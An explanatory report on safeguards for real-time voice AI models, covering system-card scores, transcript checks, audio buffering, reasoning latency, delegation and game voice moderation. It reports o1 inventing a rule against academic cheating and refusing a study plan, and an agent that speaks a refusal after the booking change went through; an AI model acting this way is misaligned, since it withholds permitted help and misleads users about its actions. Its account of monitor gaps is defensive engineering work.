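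OpenAI treats biological and chemical weapons more strictly. Its automated monitors may interrupt and end a call when they detect a potentially harmful conversation, and they can degrade the service for people who repeatedly abuse it. OpenAI does not report how quickly or how often any of these safeguards act, or how many interruptions are mistaken.

### What the system card measures

The system card compares GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode (AVM), the turn-based system it replaced, on two sets of difficult prompts. The first set came from recordings of real conversations that users had agreed to share. For the second, OpenAI generated text from its safety policies and converted it to speech. The table gives the old model's score followed by the new one's, and higher is better. The "mini" models are the smaller versions that OpenAI serves to free users.

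| Category | Real prompts, full model | Real prompts, mini | Synthetic prompts, full model | Synthetic prompts, mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
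| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

Scores on real prompts improved most for illicit behavior, such as requests for help with a crime. The two scores that fell were the full model's for emotional reliance, from 0.88 to 0.82, and the mini model's for sexual content, from 0.97 to 0.95. OpenAI describes both declines as slight and not statistically significant.

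That description depends on the number of prompts, which the card does not give. If each response was scored pass or fail, and each model answered its own random sample, a fall from 0.88 to 0.82 would become significant at about 270 prompts per model. The emotional reliance set was therefore probably smaller, although the calculation changes if both models answered the same prompts. With so few prompts, the test could miss a real decline of several points. OpenAI says it is monitoring emotional reliance now that the product is in use.

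Results on the two sets also differ for emotional reliance. On synthetic prompts, the full model's score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI explains that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that some users push persistently for an unsafe answer. A synthetic prompt states its problem clearly, so a model may handle it well and still miss the same problem when it develops slowly.

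The way OpenAI chose the prompts also favors the new models. It built the first set around cases that AVM did not yet handle well, and aimed the second at areas where it expected its existing models to do worst. If two models were equally safe overall but failed on different prompts, a test built from the first model's failures would make the second look safer. The gains on illicit behavior are probably too large for this to explain fully, but OpenAI warns that the scores do not show how safe the models are in ordinary use.

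These scores measure the safety of what the model says in response to a prompt, not the speed of the safeguards. An unsafe answer would lower the score by the same amount whether a safeguard could have stopped it after one word or only after ten seconds.

### Guardrails on a transcript that keeps growing

Companies that build agents on GPT-Live can add their own checks. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* explains that the service sends each speaker's transcript in small fragments, with approximate start and end times in milliseconds. OpenAI's example fragment contains the words "What is" and covers 200 ms. Fragments can arrive unevenly, and the software shouldn't treat a gap between them as the end of a sentence, because the gap may be only a network delay.

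The transcript also has no marker for the end of a turn. OpenAI's launch post for developers says GPT-Live-1 "natively supports turn detection", but its technical guides leave the application to group the fragments into turns. The developer therefore has to decide how much text a check should read.

OpenAI suggests running the checks on a small, fast model that returns only a brief result, such as whether the rule has been broken. In its guide to delegation, OpenAI advises developers to repeat the check whenever the transcript contains meaningful new information, and to discard results that later speech has made out of date. The requests in LateIntent-Bench require this kind of repeated check.

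GPT-Live controls when it speaks, so it may already be answering a request while the check on that request runs. A developer therefore can't use the check to withhold a reply, which LiteLLM does with the Realtime API.

Actions are easier to control than speech. OpenAI recommends keeping any action that needs approval blocked until its check has passed, and leaving it blocked if the check fails or times out. Speech still plays in those cases unless the developer adds a way to hold it back. For example, if a caller asks an appointment assistant to change another person's booking, the application refuses to run the change and tells the model to explain that it can't help. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* advises developers to verify the booking record as well as the spoken refusal, because an agent can refuse after the change has gone through.

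To redirect speech, the application sends the model a corrective instruction of up to 500 tokens, which can interrupt a sentence in progress. OpenAI's example begins with "Stop speaking immediately", which is sensible because the model may respond before it has used the whole instruction. OpenAI also warns against copying the user's words into the instruction, since they could contain an attacker's commands. The model may repeat any part of the instruction aloud, so the developer should leave out the forbidden material too.

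The service sends a confirmation when it estimates that the instruction has reached the model, but the model may still be talking. To ensure that the caller hears nothing more, the application has to mute its own audio player and discard any sound waiting in it. A developer could easily use "input_audio.mute" by mistake, which switches off the caller's microphone. The unsafe speech would then continue, and the caller could no longer interrupt it by voice.

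Long calls may also weaken a correction. When a call has used more than 90% of GPT-Live's 128,000-token context, the service moves it to a fresh copy of the model with at most 8,192 tokens of conversation history. OpenAI promises to preserve only the instructions from the start of the session, and warns that the service may summarize or omit older details. An operator who tells the model halfway through a call to avoid a subject may need to repeat the instruction later.

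### Checking 15 characters instead of 100

By default, the Agents SDK checks the text every 100 characters, which relies on the text running well ahead of the voice. GPT-Live has a shorter lead. In the migration guide's example, the player has only one second of audio left when the server finishes generating.

If the transcript arrives at speaking pace, 15 characters a second, the first 100 characters take almost seven seconds to arrive, so the check has to run on shorter pieces. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier cutoff example: the reply is unsafe from its first word, playback starts 0.3 seconds after the first character, the check takes 0.3 seconds and stopping is instant. The third column is for a check that can recognize the problem in the first piece it reads. The fourth is for a check that needs eight words, which take about 3.2 seconds to say.

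| Check runs after every | Speech in each piece | Heard if the first piece is enough | Heard if the check needs eight words | Checks in a one-minute reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 characters | 6.7 s | 6.7 s | 6.7 s | 9 |
| 30 characters | 2 s | 2.0 s | 4.0 s | 30 |
| 15 characters | 1 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s | 60 |
| 3 characters | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 3.2 s | 300 |

Checking every 15 characters instead of every 100 saves more than five seconds when a single phrase, such as a slur, reveals the problem. The saving is smaller when the check needs most of a sentence. Checking every three characters, about one fragment, spares the listener only another 0.8 seconds and requires five times as many checks. It would also give the classifier many more half-finished phrases to misjudge. Checking about once a second looks like a reasonable compromise, perhaps with an immediate search of each fragment for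 words on a fixed list.

If a full second of audio were waiting in the player, the listener would hear 0.7 seconds less in each case, or nothing where the table gives only 0.2 seconds. In practice, stopping also takes time, particularly if the developer relies on an instruction to the model instead of muting the player.

GPT-Live doesn't transcribe some of the sounds in its audio, such as laughter, so some unsafe sounds never reach the transcript. A developer's server can receive a copy of the audio in both directions over a second connection to the call, and could run an audio classifier on it. The developer has to set this up, because GPT-Live doesn't automatically pass the audio along when it delegates a question to another model. To recognize voicemail, OpenAI similarly suggests sending a copy of the incoming call to a separate Realtime session.

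### Holding the audio until it passes

For most applications, OpenAI recommends checking the transcript while the conversation continues. A developer who can't accept any unsafe speech can instead hold the audio until the matching transcript arrives, check the transcript, and play only the audio that passes. If the check fails or times out, or if the transcript is missing, OpenAI advises discarding the audio and playing a safe substitute.

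This is the broadcaster's delay line applied to a conversation, and its first drawback is the added wait. If the software cuts the audio into two-second pieces and each check takes 0.3 seconds, every reply starts 2.3 seconds later. GPT-Live took a median of 2.4 seconds to give a substantive answer in the freight negotiations, so the median wait would become 4.7 seconds, longer than the 4 seconds at which Maslych and colleagues found the experience degraded.

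The delay also disrupts the timing that a full-duplex model is designed to provide. An "mm-hm" would reach the caller more than two seconds late, in the middle of a different thought. If the caller objected to something, the model would already be two seconds further into its answer than the caller had heard, and might apply the objection to a later sentence.

The software also has to decide where each piece ends. A pause is the natural place to cut, but GPT-Live doesn't provide a pause detector for its own speech, and no event marks the end of a reply. LiveKit, whose software connects GPT-Live to apps and phone lines, detects the boundaries from the loudness of the sound. It treats speech as one turn until there is a pause of about half a second. If a developer held back each whole turn for checking and the model talked for eight seconds without such a pause, the caller would wait about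 8.8 seconds more: eight for the speech, half a second to confirm the pause and 0.3 seconds for the check.

Even a clear pause may not mean the answer is complete, since the model could still be generating the rest. A developer whose rule applies to whole answers, such as a requirement that medical advice include a warning, has to define completeness by something other than a pause.

Discarded speech remains in the model's context, so the model continues as though the caller had heard it. According to LiveKit, developers can't correct this because GPT-Live does not support truncation, which removes unheard speech from a Realtime conversation. For example, if the check withholds an explanation of how to pick a lock, the model might go on to "the second step", and a check that read only the new sentence would find little wrong with it. The check should therefore keep the withheld text in its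 own record.

A developer can remove the passage by starting a new session and supplying the conversation so far without it. GPT-Live accepts up to 128 messages and 8,192 tokens of history at the start of a session. The developer would have to cover the break with a stock phrase, and the new session would lose everything the text did not record, such as the caller's tone.

Discarding audio when a check times out can also remove harmless speech that the caller needs to hear, because most delayed checks concern harmless speech. Suppose an agent says, "You can take it with food. Never take it with alcohol," and the check on the second sentence times out. The caller hears the permission but not the warning, while the model's context contains both. If the caller later asks whether there is anything else to know, the model may not repeat the warning, because its context shows that the warning was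 already given. Once a piece has been lost, it is safer to stop the answer there, play the substitute and have the model start again than to skip the piece and continue.

### What LiveKit and Google document

LiveKit's documentation describes the limits of controlling GPT-Live in more detail than OpenAI's launch material does. A developer can stop playing the model's audio, but the model keeps generating speech until it stops on its own. LiveKit's software can cut the audio when the caller speaks only if the developer adds a separate voice activity detector to recognize speech. Without one, the audio plays until the model stops.

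GPT-Live can't read out a safety message word for word, so LiveKit requires a separate speech synthesizer for fixed wording. The model never receives the synthesizer's audio and may speak at the same time, so a caller in distress could hear GPT-Live talking over a crisis line's number. The developer has to mute GPT-Live while the message plays and then send it text stating what the caller heard. LiveKit recommends a cascade where exact wording is essential.

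Google announced its comparable product, Gemini 3.8 Live, on September 15 (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*). It can run tools in the background while it keeps speaking, according to *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe* (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026). Developers therefore have to control its actions and speech separately, as they do with GPT-Live.

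The safety report for an earlier version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), lists six kinds of content that Google's policies aim to prevent, including hate speech, dangerous content and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. It describes automated tests, human evaluation and a safety review before release. It gives scores for three capability tests but none for safety, and for mitigations it refers readers to the report on Gemini 3 Pro, the model Flash Live is based on. Google DeepMind has since issued a separate report for the 3.8 audio models, so the March report is not a reliable guide to the current product.

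Google also offers content filters, some with adjustable thresholds and others that developers can't adjust. But Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* applies to Gemini's text generation models, so a developer should not assume that the same settings protect a live voice call. Developers who check the transcript themselves face a smaller problem. According to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview*, a single server message can contain both audio and transcript, but software written for the previous model may handle only one of them. If that software played the audio and ignored the transcript, the agent would talk normally while the guardrail received nothing to check.

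OpenAI's report is the more informative of the two because it publishes safety scores and lists what the system does when it detects a problem, but that does not make GPT-Live the safer product. Neither report gives the time from the first unsafe word until the speech stops, so an operator who needs that figure has to measure it in test calls recorded at the listener's end.

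## Fast talkers and slow thinkers: what happens to reasoning about safety

The checks described so far are separate programs that judge a request or a reply. A model can also do some of this checking itself by reasoning about a request before it answers, but a voice model that has to start talking within about a second has almost no time to do so. How much this reduces safety depends on how much the reasoning contributes to it, and the evidence on that is mixed.

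### Teaching a model to reason about the rules

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, usually hidden from the user, before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series models to use these steps to reason about safety. The method teaches models the text of the safety rules directly, whereas earlier training left them to infer the rules from examples of good and bad answers.

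OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. It puts the relevant rules in the model's instructions and collects the resulting reasoning and answers. It then removes the rules and trains the model on these examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules unprompted. Finally, a second model with access to the rules scores the first model's new answers, and the first model learns from the scores.

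OpenAI's example is a request written in a simple letter-substitution code. The model decodes it in its hidden reasoning, finds that the user wants payment methods the police cannot trace, checks this against the rules and refuses. OpenAI attributes some earlier failures to models having to "respond instantly", and voice assistants still have to.

OpenAI's (2024) safety report compares o1, the first full model in the series, with GPT-4o, which answers without such reasoning. On a set of difficult requests, 92% of o1's answers contained no unsafe content, compared with 71.3% of GPT-4o's. Of the harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program, o1 answered 94% and GPT-4o answered 92.4%. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

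Reasoning can also lead to needless refusals. In one case, o1 invented a rule against academic cheating and then refused to help a student write a study plan for a university application. An automated monitor found invented rules behind 0.09% of about 100,000 responses.

### How much of the gain comes from the reasoning

A cleaner test is to run the same model with its reasoning on and off. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, did this with four open models of roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters, using 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. They generated 32 answers to each prompt in each setting. For 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set, most answers had the same outcome with reasoning on or off. No model improved on both sets. With reasoning on, three models tended to comply more often with both harmful and harmless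 requests, and the fourth tended to refuse more of both.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict the final outcome from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. It was right 76% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. In these models, the reasoning seems mostly to follow a decision largely reached by the end of the prompt.

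Larger commercial models show a similarly small effect. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared the two modes in Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and found that the rate of its main category of refusals changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning made mid-sized models safer but made larger ones more likely to give harmful advice that a user could act on.

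Reasoning helps more when the harm is not obvious. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested requests whose purpose emerged only from several scattered pieces of text. More reasoning effort increased refusals, though unsafe answers still occurred. Reasoning may also help a model avoid refusing too much. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that a very small model trained by one method to refuse immediately, without reasoning, refused 83.6% of harmless test prompts.

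A voice model that skips reasoning therefore probably loses little on blatantly harmful requests and more on ambiguous ones. Training a smaller, faster model on a stronger model's reasoning only partly solves this. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) found that small models trained this way kept some of their earlier unsafe behavior. Generating eight answers and choosing the one least like the small model's output before training reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average. But the method compares finished answers, so a voice system would have to generate all eight in full before playing a word.

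### Three seconds for 300 tokens

If a model writes *n* tokens of hidden reasoning at *v* tokens a second before the first word of its answer, the added delay is:

delay = *n* / *v*

At 100 tokens a second, 300 tokens of reasoning take three seconds. That would raise the total in Twilio's budget from 1,115 ms to about 4.1 seconds, just past the point where Maslych and colleagues found that the experience degraded. The budget leaves 215 ms before the platform's upper limit, enough for about 21 tokens, or one sentence of reasoning.

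Text models often use far more reasoning tokens than a spoken reply allows. *Exstill* (2026) reports that raising the reasoning effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, using about 2.5 times as many tokens. An answer to a competition mathematics problem grew from 4,600 tokens to 11,400. At 100 tokens a second, those answers would take 46 seconds and nearly two minutes. Deciding whether to refuse a request should take far fewer tokens, but even a few hundred are too many for most telephone replies.

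Safety reasoning might not need to be that long. If the outcome is usually settled after a fifth of the reasoning, as Ri and colleagues found, 60 tokens might be almost as effective as 300 and take only 0.6 seconds. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) likewise made models safer by correcting only the first steps of their reasoning, with little added time. The model still does its usual reasoning, though, so the method does not make it fast enough for speech.

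Cutting the reasoning short may also worsen the results. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) describes a procedure in which a model considers rules about behavior, then rules about safety, and then revises the whole answer. Results fell when the researchers left out any of the three steps.

Alternatively, the system can talk while it reasons. OpenAI's examples of preambles for GPT-Realtime-2 include "one moment while I look into it". This takes about 2.8 seconds to say, which would be enough time for 280 tokens of reasoning. The phrase would be tiresome before every reply, and it sounds like agreement, which is awkward if a refusal follows. According to Microsoft's *gpt realtime 2*, the model outputs the preamble and then the final answer but does not expose the reasoning between them, so an operator's own safety check can't scan that reasoning for early signs of trouble.

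### What voice models gave up for speed

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, measured how well voice systems reason. Their benchmark, VERA, has 2,931 spoken questions adapted from written tests of mathematics, web research, science, memory for long documents and factual knowledge. They tested 12 voice systems on these questions and compared the results with those of text models. The table shows some of the results. For text models, "first response" means the first written token.

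| System | First response | Mathematics | Average of five subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi (voice) | 0.13 s | 0% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (voice) | 0.87 s | 3.5% | 10.3% |
| GPT-realtime (voice) | 2.69 s | 6.1% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o (text) | 1.04 s | 10.4% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5, low effort (text) | 4.54 s | 74.8% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5, high effort (text) | 35.9 s | 63.5% | 54.0% |

GPT-realtime trails GPT-5 by nearly 69 percentage points in mathematics, but speaking accounts for little of that gap. GPT-4o scored only 10.4% even though it works in text. Most of the gap is between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which reasons before answering. VERA therefore mainly measures how much performance drops when a system has no time to reason or uses a model that cannot.

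Extra thinking time doesn't help every model. With thinking mode on, the open voice model Audio Flamingo 3 took 15.1 seconds to begin responding instead of 2.4, and its average score fell from 1.7% to 1.5%.

Newer voice models do much better. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* gives results for GPT-Realtime-2 on Big Bench Audio, a different and apparently easier test of spoken reasoning. Moving from the minimal setting to the high setting raised the model's score from 71.8% to 96.6% and its time to first audio from 1.12 to 2.33 seconds. Two competitors scored slightly higher than the high setting with less delay. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 scored 97.1% with a delay of 1.25 seconds, and Step-Audio R1.1 Realtime scored 97.6% with 1.51 seconds. Reasoning in speech is getting faster, although all these delays exceed the 885 ms that Twilio allows for an entire agent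 platform.

None of these scores measures safety. A model can solve logic puzzles and still help a fraudster, and comparisons of text models with reasoning on and off show that refusals do not reliably improve with reasoning. Thinking Machines published one of the few comparisons of voice models' safety at different reasoning settings, using HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. GPT-Realtime-2 refused 99.5% of the requests at minimal effort and 100% at its highest. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live refused 99% at minimal effort and 98% at high.

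Those requests were in writing, and the models refused so many of them that the test had little room to show a difference. The test also did not count needless refusals. OpenAI offers five levels of reasoning effort for GPT-Realtime-2, with low as the default, but its launch announcement gives no safety score for any of them. A developer who picks a faster setting doesn't know how it will affect refusals on a call.

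Artificial Analysis' (2026) public speech-to-speech index gives equal weight to reasoning, conversational timing and task completion, but doesn't measure safety. Users may not push developers toward more reasoning either. In Artificial Analysis' *Ranking da Speech Agent Arena*, people held live conversations without knowing which model they were talking to. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was rated 1046 at minimal reasoning effort and 1014 at high effort, a difference within the margin of error.

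### Choosing a smaller model to save time

A smaller model is faster because each token takes less computation. TML-Interaction-Small, the Thinking Machines model that works in 200 ms micro-turns, has 276 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, saves computation as it does in Uber's classifier. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026) reports that the most similar model of known size has 9 billion parameters. Thinking Machines has trained larger models, but wrote in May 2026 that they were "currently too slow to serve in this setting".

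In a turn-based system, a slow model only delays the reply, but a full-duplex model has to finish each micro-turn before the next one arrives. Suppose a larger model needs 250 ms to process each 200 ms micro-turn. It falls another 50 ms behind each time, and after ten seconds of conversation it is 2.5 seconds late. A preamble cannot cover this delay, because the delay keeps growing and the preamble would be late too.

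Even a model that keeps up has little time for hidden reasoning. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* reports up to 160 tokens a second for Inkling-Small, which has the same parameter counts as TML-Interaction-Small. At that speed, 300 tokens of reasoning would take 1.9 seconds, or more than nine micro-turns.

Smaller models are not always less safe. SafeRBench combines ten measures of a model's reasoning and answers into an overall safety score out of 100. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, the score rose from 34 for the smallest model to 51 for the largest, but in the Qwen3 family it peaked at 76 for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and fell to 54 for a 235-billion-parameter one. Size seemed to matter in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-Live, where the mini model scored below the full one in all six categories of real prompts.

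### Reasoning while someone is talking

A model could use much of the time in a conversation for reasoning. Lin, Hu and colleagues point to STITCH, a 2025 method by Chiang and colleagues in which the model continues reasoning while the listener hears speech it has already generated. A ten-token clause takes about three seconds to say. A model that writes 100 tokens a second could produce the next clause in 0.1 seconds and use the other 2.9 seconds for 290 tokens of reasoning. A speech-to-speech model would have less time to reason because it must also generate the sound.

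Once the first clause is playing, the model can reason with almost no added delay. The first clause is harder because nothing is playing while the model prepares it. A mathematics tutor can safely begin by restating the problem, but when the question is whether to help at all, the opening words often contain the decision. If the model starts with "Yes, you can" and then recognizes a danger as it reasons, it has to take back something the user has heard.

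Reasoning while the user talks would avoid this, because the model could finish before its reply begins. A request that takes four seconds to say leaves time for 400 tokens of reasoning. But the reasoning can cover only what the user has said so far, and the harmful requests in LateIntent-Bench sound harmless until their endings. Ri and colleagues found that the internal signal predicting a refusal was weak through most of a written prompt and rose sharply near the end. A model could recall which rules apply to the topic while the user is still talking, but it would still have to make or revise its decision after the last words.

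Either approach could improve reasoning without making spoken answers safer. VERA could not measure any effect on safety because the benchmark contains no safety questions.

### Handing the question to a slower model

GPT-Live and TML-Interaction-Small both divide the work between two models. In this arrangement, called delegation, a fast model keeps talking to the user while a slower, stronger one works on difficult questions. In Thinking Machines' design, the fast model sends the whole conversation along with the question. The background model returns its results piece by piece, and the fast model works them in at a suitable moment. On Big Bench Audio, this raised accuracy from 75.7% to 96.5%.

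In ChatGPT, GPT-Live delegates to GPT-5.5. Uberti and Malkani explain that the server loads the conversation into the stronger model when the call begins, so it is ready before the first question. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that GPT-Live-1 at its high setting scored 84.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 45.3% for the previous voice mode.

OpenAI states that delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it. If a user asks how to make a dangerous chemical and GPT-Live delegates the question, GPT-5.5 determines the response. To that extent, delegation provides the deliberation that a fast model lacks.

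The stronger model also has limited time, because the fast model can keep a conversation going only briefly. OpenAI therefore adjusted the stronger model's reasoning effort and output length to get quicker results. Users who select the Instant setting get GPT-5.5 Instant in the background, while Medium and High use GPT-5.5 Thinking. GPT-Live-1 mini, the weaker voice model and the default for free users, can call only GPT-5.5 Instant, the less deliberate of the two background models.

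The reasoning model's answer can change when the voice model reads it out. OpenAI trains GPT-Live to paraphrase the results it reads out. Lin, Hu and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which GPT-5 did the reasoning and a faster model, Llama 3.3 70B, turned it into speech. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 74.8% to 59.1%, largely because the narrating model introduced contradictions. On questions that required exact wording from a long document, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 0.2%. GPT-Live may paraphrase more reliably, but a shorter spoken version could leave out a warning such as "never with alcohol".

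OpenAI also lets developers who use GPT-Live through the API replace the stronger model. In this mode, the developer's own software receives the delegated task and can use any model or service. The answer then benefits only from the safety training of whatever the developer chose. But the developer can check the full result and remove parts of it before GPT-Live receives it. This works like a blocking check without the silence, because the fast model can keep talking in the meantime.

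The fast model's speech during that time gets no such review. In the freight negotiations, GPT-Live often began speaking before the tool's result arrived. A model can harmlessly say "I'm checking the rules on that," but if it says "That should be fine, let me confirm," it has already given the user an answer.

### Conversations that never look like a task

Delegation protects the user only when the fast model decides to delegate. Developers can influence that decision through the model's instructions. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* notes that, for one test of customer-service tasks, GPT-Live-1 received extra instructions to hand over reasoning and tool calls. An operator could similarly instruct it to hand over every question about medicine doses.

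That approach works when the risk has a recognizable topic. It works less well when someone talks to the assistant every evening and says it understands them better than their friends do. Each remark is easy to answer, and a reply like "I'm always here for you" needs no search or calculation. The risk is that the user comes to depend on the assistant, which is not apparent from any single remark.

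OpenAI's results fit this concern but don't prove it. The company ran its GPT-Live safety tests with delegation switched on. On real prompts, the full model improved most on illicit behavior, where a request often resembles a task, and did worse only on emotional reliance. That drop was not statistically significant, and OpenAI does not report how often the model delegated in either category. Running the same prompts with delegation off, and counting how often the model delegates when it is on, would show how much of the safety came from the stronger model.

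Even when it doesn't delegate, the fast model has its own safety training, and OpenAI's separate checks run alongside the conversation. Ri and colleagues' results also suggest that a trained model can settle many clear cases without deliberating. But emotional reliance is seldom a clear case, and slower reasoning about the whole conversation might help with it.

Dependence also leaves plenty of time for reasoning, because it usually develops over many minutes or days. Dangerous instructions can do harm within one sentence, but a verdict on dependence is still useful if it arrives ten seconds late. An operator could send the transcript to a reasoning model every 30 seconds, whether or not the fast model had escalated the call. A ten-minute call would need 20 reviews.

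GPT-Live's API already lets a developer deliver the result to the fast model, which can use it in later replies without reading it aloud when it arrives. The result might be a note that the user has mentioned being alone several times, with a suggestion to ask about friends or family. A false alarm would do little harm, because the user would hear only a slightly different question. But both companies describe a background model that starts work on a question only when the fast model delegates it, so an operator would have to build this kind of review separately.

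## Live voice chat: acting during the conversation or afterwards

When harm builds up slowly, a safety check can still help even if its result arrives after the words are heard. Since 2023, game companies have used software to check players' voice chat for slurs, threats and harassment, which is the longest record of automated moderation of live speech. The two best-documented systems, at Roblox and in Call of Duty, let the words through and then warn, mute or suspend the speaker.

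### Roblox: a warning within 15 seconds

Roblox is a platform where users, many of them children and teenagers, play games made by other users. Its software checks written messages in milliseconds and blocks those that break the rules before anyone reads them. Roblox (2025) explains that speech "can't be blocked in the same way", so a classifier checks it within 15 seconds. If the classifier finds a violation, a second model determines the penalty. Users first get an on-screen notice with the rule they broke and an option to appeal. Users who keep breaking the rules can lose access to voice chat.

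Computation takes up little of those 15 seconds. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) reports that 75% of utterances were shorter than 15 seconds, so the engineers chose a window of that length to give the classifier enough context. The fastest of three early versions of the classifier needed 50 ms per second of audio, or 0.75 seconds for a full window. Most speakers have finished the remark by the time the classifier returns a result, so a warning can influence only what they say next.

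Roblox users produced 1.1 million hours of speech a day in early 2025. Listening to all of it would take 137,500 people working eight hours a day. By June 2026, Roblox's voice safety classifier was handling up to 10,000 requests a second, according to the company's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026). The version Roblox publishes for others to use catches 61% of violations at a 1% false positive rate.

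### Call of Duty: software flags, Activision decides

Activision, which publishes the Call of Duty shooting games, uses ToxMod, a system from the start-up Modulate. Modulate's *The Impact of AI Voice Moderation* describes three stages. First, a filter runs on the live conversation and picks out parts that deserve attention. A deeper analysis then considers slang, tone and the other players' reactions. Finally, likely violations go to Activision for review.

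The first filter does not transcribe every word. *Hearing the Problem*, a New York University case study (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2025), gives examples of what triggers a closer look: someone shouting or crying, players going unusually quiet, or an unknown adult drawing a child into a one-to-one conversation. Modulate's chief executive, Mike Pappas, compares this to a parent at a playground who keeps an eye on the children without following each one. This approach protects privacy to some extent and saves money.

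ToxMod only submits reports, and Activision decides the penalty, according to an official FAQ quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Call of Duty now uses AI to find and ban jerks*. Activision can mute a player in voice and text chat across the game or restrict other social features, according to Call of Duty's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (January 2024). Activision's progress reports do not state how long after an offense a penalty usually comes. Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) reports more than 8 million warnings and 8.3 million penalties since the release of Black Ops 6 in October 2024, including those for text and usernames.

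### Why the services let speech through

To block speech, a voice chat system would have to hold every remark until it passed a check, but a player who shouts "behind you" needs teammates to hear it at once. Delay matters less in text chat, where Activision blocked more than 45 million messages in under a year, according to Call of Duty's October 2024 progress report.

A half-second audio buffer might still catch some abuse by silencing certain words. In a conference talk reported in PC Gamer's *Humans still surpass machines*, Roblox's Kiran Bhat said that a list of 50 keywords captures the "vast majority" of offenses. But the buffer would slow every conversation, and a keyword alone isn't enough to tell whether a player is attacking a stranger or joking with a friend. In *Call of Duty* data from late 2023, ToxMod flagged players more often when they had friends on their team, and some of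 those insults may have been banter that nobody minded.

False alarms are a larger obstacle because offenses are rare. *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2025) analyzed 207 million records, each covering one player in one match. ToxMod had flagged toxic speech in 0.037% of them. At that rate, about 372 in a million records would contain toxic speech. A check with Roblox's published accuracy would catch 227 of those and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless records, or 44 for every correct alarm. This estimate is rough because Roblox measures accuracy on short clips and ToxMod's count omits any toxic speech it missed. It still shows why a company might send a mild warning on such evidence but hesitate to cut someone off.

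Further review can remove most of these errors. Modulate's *Voice Moderation in Grand Theft Auto Online* reports precision above 98% for ToxMod in that game, where human moderators also make the final decision. People calculate the figure each week from a sample Modulate supplies.

Cost matters too. Pappas told Olaizola Rosenblat that analyzing one hour of speech costs as much as processing millions of tokens of written text. Morrier and colleagues therefore treat listening as something to ration. Let *c* be the cost of monitoring one player for one match, as a fraction of the value of detecting an offense. The operator should monitor when:

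P(player is toxic) > *c*

If *c* is 0.001, monitoring is worthwhile only for players with more than a 0.1% chance of offending. The researchers' algorithm estimates that chance from eight facts available before the match, such as skill, friends on the team and recent reports. At any given level of monitoring, it detected more toxic speech than methods based only on each player's past offenses. But nobody checks the unmonitored speech, either live or afterwards.

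### What the penalties changed

Most of the evidence on later behavior comes from the companies that run or sell these systems. The exception in the table below is *Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games* (Li, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the California Institute of Technology and Activision.

| Service | Reported change | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Roblox, first use of warnings | 15.3% fewer severe abuse reports, 11.4% fewer violations per minute of speech | Roblox |
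| Roblox, United States, after the first launch | Over 50% fewer abuse reports per hour of speech | Roblox |
| Call of Duty, June to October 2024 | 67% fewer repeat voice offenders | Activision |
| Call of Duty, December 2024 to November 2025 | Repeat offense rates down 43% in Black Ops 6 and 38% in Warzone | Activision |
| Grand Theft Auto Online, October 2023 to late 2025 | Share of players breaking the rules in a given week down from 3.2% to 0.49% | Modulate |
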